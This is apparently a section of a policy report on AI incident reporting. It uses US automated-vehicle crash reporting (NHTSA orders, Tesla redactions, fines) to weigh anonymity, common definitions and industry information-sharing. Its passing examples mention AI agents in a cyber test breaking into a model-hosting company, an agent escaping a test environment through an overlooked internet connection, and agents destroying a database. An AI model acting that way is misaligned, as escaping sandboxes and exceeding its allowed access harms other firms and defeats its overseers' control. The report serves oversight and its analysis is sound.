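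Publishing only anonymous summaries doesn't hide which firm had which incidents when so few firms report. If two firms file all the reports, each can subtract its own incidents from the total to get the other's. If there are five firms and four publish their own figures, anyone can work out the fifth's. A description can also identify the firm. Anyone who follows the industry would recognise the firm in "agents in a cyber test broke into a company that hosts AI models", even with the name removed.

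In the running example, a perfectly anonymous report costs a firm no more than silence does. If readers work out the firm's name half the time, the fine needed to make reporting cheaper than silence is about $58 million, half of the $117 million needed when reports name the firm. Readers may also guess wrong and blame a firm that had no incident.

### Crash reports for automated vehicles

The closest precedent is American crash reporting for automated vehicles, in which competing companies must report possible failures of their own software. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) imposed this duty on named companies in June 2021 through a Standing General Order. The companies had one day to report serious crashes, according to FleetOwner's *NHTSA institutes ADAS crash reporting* (2021). NHTSA replaced the order that August with its *First Amended Standing General Order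 2021-01* (2021) and amended it again in 2023 and 2025. The current version, the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), allows five days.

The order covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving at least in some conditions, and driver-assistance systems, which steer and control speed while a human stays attentive. A company must report a crash if the system was on at any time in the last 30 seconds before it and one of these things happened:

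- somebody died or went to hospital
- an air bag inflated
- a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user
- a vehicle had to be towed away (automated driving systems only).

For automated driving systems, companies also file monthly reports of less serious crashes if the damage probably exceeds $1,000. They include crashes with less damage if the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved. Most of these criteria are factual, so an employee can apply them without judging whether the software was at fault.

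The deadline starts when the company has "notice" of a crash. Even an unverified news story or customer complaint counts as notice, so a company can't delay its report until an investigation ends, as it may be able to under California's AI law. But a company doesn't have to look for crashes.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated two fatal crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise driver-assistance system. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* recounts that Ford learned of one two weeks later, from a social media post, and of the other a month later, when the investigators called. Ford collected data from its cars to evaluate the system, but had not designed the collection to report crashes. The NTSB also found that manufacturers differed in how many incidents they reported and in where they got their information.

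Consumer Reports wants manufacturers to be required to identify crashes if they have the technical ability. That requirement would apply to a firm like Ford, but it might lead others to avoid building the ability. The NTSB recommends that NHTSA require new cars with these systems to notify the manufacturer of reportable crashes, so manufacturers couldn't escape the duty by leaving the ability out. An AI law could likewise require every developer to monitor its agents to the same minimum standard.

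NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that a manufacturer whose cars send back detailed data may report more crashes than one that relies on customer complaints. Tesla accounts for roughly 85% of all driver-assistance reports, nearly 4,000 crashes, according to Electrek, a news site that covers electric vehicles. Electrek believes that Tesla's cars also drive more miles with these systems on than any other company's. Tesla's share of reports is therefore very weak evidence about whether its system is more dangerous than its rivals'.

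The order could have settled the matter by requiring mileage, but companies don't have to tell NHTSA how many vehicles they operate or how far they drive, so journalists have to estimate. Fortune (2026) estimated that Tesla's robotaxis had driven about 800,000 miles in Austin by mid-January. They had 14 crashes, or one every 57,000 miles. Tesla's own benchmark for human drivers is a minor collision every 229,000 miles, so the robotaxis' crash rate is about four times as high. It is more than eight times as high as the rate implied by a 500,000-mile benchmark, which Fortune attributes to NHTSA.

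Chance alone can't explain even the smaller gap. With 14 crashes, the 95% range runs from one crash every 34,000 miles to one every 105,000. But the mileage is an estimate, and a company must report scrapes that a human driver might not report to anyone, so the comparison justifies an investigation but doesn't measure how much worse the robotaxis are.

### Crashes as business secrets

NHTSA lets companies claim that three parts of a crash report are business secrets: the software version, whether the vehicle was operating within the conditions its system was designed for, and the narrative of what happened. It asks them to mark only the words that need protection. But it withholds whatever they mark from the public until its chief counsel rules on the claim, so a company that claims too much still keeps that information secret at least until then.

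According to Electrek, Tesla has redacted the narrative in 99.9% of its driver-assistance reports, and almost no other carmaker does this. Electrek also reports that Tesla has fought in court to keep crash data secret, arguing that its release would cause "financial harm". Releasing the data probably would cause financial harm, but that doesn't make it a trade secret. NHTSA points out that police and public databases already provide most information of this kind. Other carmakers also publish their narratives, which suggests that a company can compete without hiding them.

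Robotaxi operators differed just as sharply in how much they disclosed. Noah Washington, writing for Torque News, counted 697 incidents that Waymo had reported with full explanations and 18 that Tesla had reported with every narrative redacted. In May 2026, Tesla refiled its older robotaxi reports with the narratives public. Electrek counted 17 separate crashes in them, dating back to July 2025. At least two happened while a remote operator was driving, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. Readers of the redacted versions could easily have blamed the software for those crashes, so redaction can make a company look worse as well as better.

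AI developers would have a stronger case for secrecy than carmakers, because an incident inside a company's network has no police report and may involve an unreleased model. An AI law could still list in advance which fields a firm may claim as secret, as NHTSA does. It should also set a deadline for the authority to rule on each claim, after which the text becomes public unless the authority has accepted the claim.

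The 2025 amendment reduced the work of reporting, but it also removed two checks on completeness. Companies used to file a report every month, even if they had nothing new. Now they file only when they have something to report, so NHTSA can't tell whether a company that files nothing had nothing to report or failed to report it. Several companies involved in one crash, such as a carmaker and its software supplier, also used to report it separately. Now one report is usually enough unless another company has different information. This prevents double counting, but it also leaves NHTSA with fewer overlapping reports, which would have helped it find companies that don't report.

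NHTSA can fine a company up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a cap of about $139 million for a related series of violations. If one unreported crash counts as one violation, hiding it for a year could cost about $10 million. Cruise paid far less for omitting from its crash reports that its robotaxi had dragged a pedestrian.

### Which remedies would help most

Common definitions and exposure figures would do the most to make comparisons fair, and they would take little effort to introduce. Sidhu and colleagues observe that AI has no standard way to classify incidents, which makes it hard to compare firms' classifications, and they propose a common reporting template. The form should also ask for the number of agent runs and the share the firm monitored.

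Developers may object that the number of runs reveals how much business they do. The authority could keep the exact figure confidential and publish only a range. It would have to be careful with rates too, since anyone who knows that a firm had 16 incidents, at a rate of 2 per million runs, can work out that it completed 8 million. NHTSA gives reports of the same crash a shared identifier. AI authorities in different states could do the same, so that three filings about one incident aren't mistaken for three incidents.

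A trusted intermediary, like NASA in aviation, mainly helps rivals learn from an incident without exposing the firm that reported it. If governments ran separate systems for learning and accountability, as Wei and Heim suggest, an intermediary could receive reports of near misses while the authority receives reports of serious incidents. Because there are so few developers, the intermediary would have to remove more than names to keep a firm from being identified. For example, Anthropic overlooked a live internet connection on its test machines. A warning to check for such connections would be useful to every developer and wouldn't reveal whose machines they were.

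Delayed publication works well alongside this. The intermediary could send developers a technical warning within days, and the authority could publish the full account a year later, when the model involved may no longer be secret. Delay protects a firm's reputation less than its secrets, because the firm can still lose customers when the account comes out. Until then, customers have to choose between developers without knowing about the incident. Partial publication has the same drawback, as the redacted Tesla crashes show.

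Competition law restricts agreements between rivals, so developers may worry that sharing incident reports is illegal. An antitrust exemption would remove that worry. Gordon and colleagues explain that sharing information can matter because, in economists' models of trade associations, members that share figures on costs or demand can set prices and output more profitably. An incident report could contain similar information, such as a release date or how much computing power a firm has. Lawmakers could declare it legal for developers to exchange specified facts about incidents, without exempting exchanges about prices, customers or release plans.

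Clearance allows firms to share information, but it doesn't remove their reasons for staying silent or ensure that what they share is true. Ziv (1993), whom Gordon and colleagues cite, found that competitors who exchange cost figures have an incentive to understate them. Developers that exchange incident figures would have a similar incentive, so somebody would have to check the figures against logs.

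Giving every firm the same duties has its largest effect on whether firms report at all. In the payoff table, when the law is enforced on only one firm, that firm reports and the other free-rides. OpenAI's complaint that California has singled it out would be weaker if the state asked every developer the same questions.

Firms in different countries are much further from having equal reporting duties. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) examined public information on 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% (at most seven) had relatively stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba have a duty to report, but the Future of Life Institute describes it as mainly concerning unlawful content, not catastrophic risks.

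A state can act before others do by applying its law to any developer that offers a model there, as New York does. It may struggle to inspect a foreign firm's logs, but it can at least require the same filings from every developer that sells to its residents.

### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

Developers already have one arrangement for sharing information. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, signed an agreement in 2025, and the signatories include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to the Future of Life Institute, it covers three kinds of information:

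- vulnerabilities and flaws that could compromise an AI system's safety or security
- threats involving unauthorised access to frontier models or manipulation of them
- capabilities that could cause harm to society on a large scale.

A hole in a test environment would probably fit the first category, and an attempt to steal a model's weights the second. Sharing this information is useful to rivals, but none of the categories is a record of incidents. A firm could describe the hole without saying that an agent had escaped through it, how many times, or whom it had harmed. Even if every member shared everything the agreement covers, nobody could count incidents from it.

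The agreement is also narrow. It covers risks to national security and public safety, such as biological weapons and advanced cyberattacks, so it might not cover an agent that destroys a small company's database. Members share information with each other, so an authority may learn nothing. The Future of Life Institute also found no public evidence that xAI, the developer of Grok, systematically shares such information with the industry.

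It is hard to tell whether the agreement works, because the Institute found it unclear how the agreement is implemented and used. The events of July 2026 are not encouraging, since Anthropic began its search only after OpenAI's public announcement. But OpenAI may have had nothing to share before then, since it had only just linked the attack to its own agents. Members may also have exchanged other warnings that never became public.

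The Forum is also not a trusted intermediary like NASA, because its members are the firms whose failures are at issue. An authority could make the agreement more useful, without reading what members share, by requiring each developer to state every year how many warnings it had sent to the others and how many it had received. It could then ask any developer that had received dozens and sent none to explain why.
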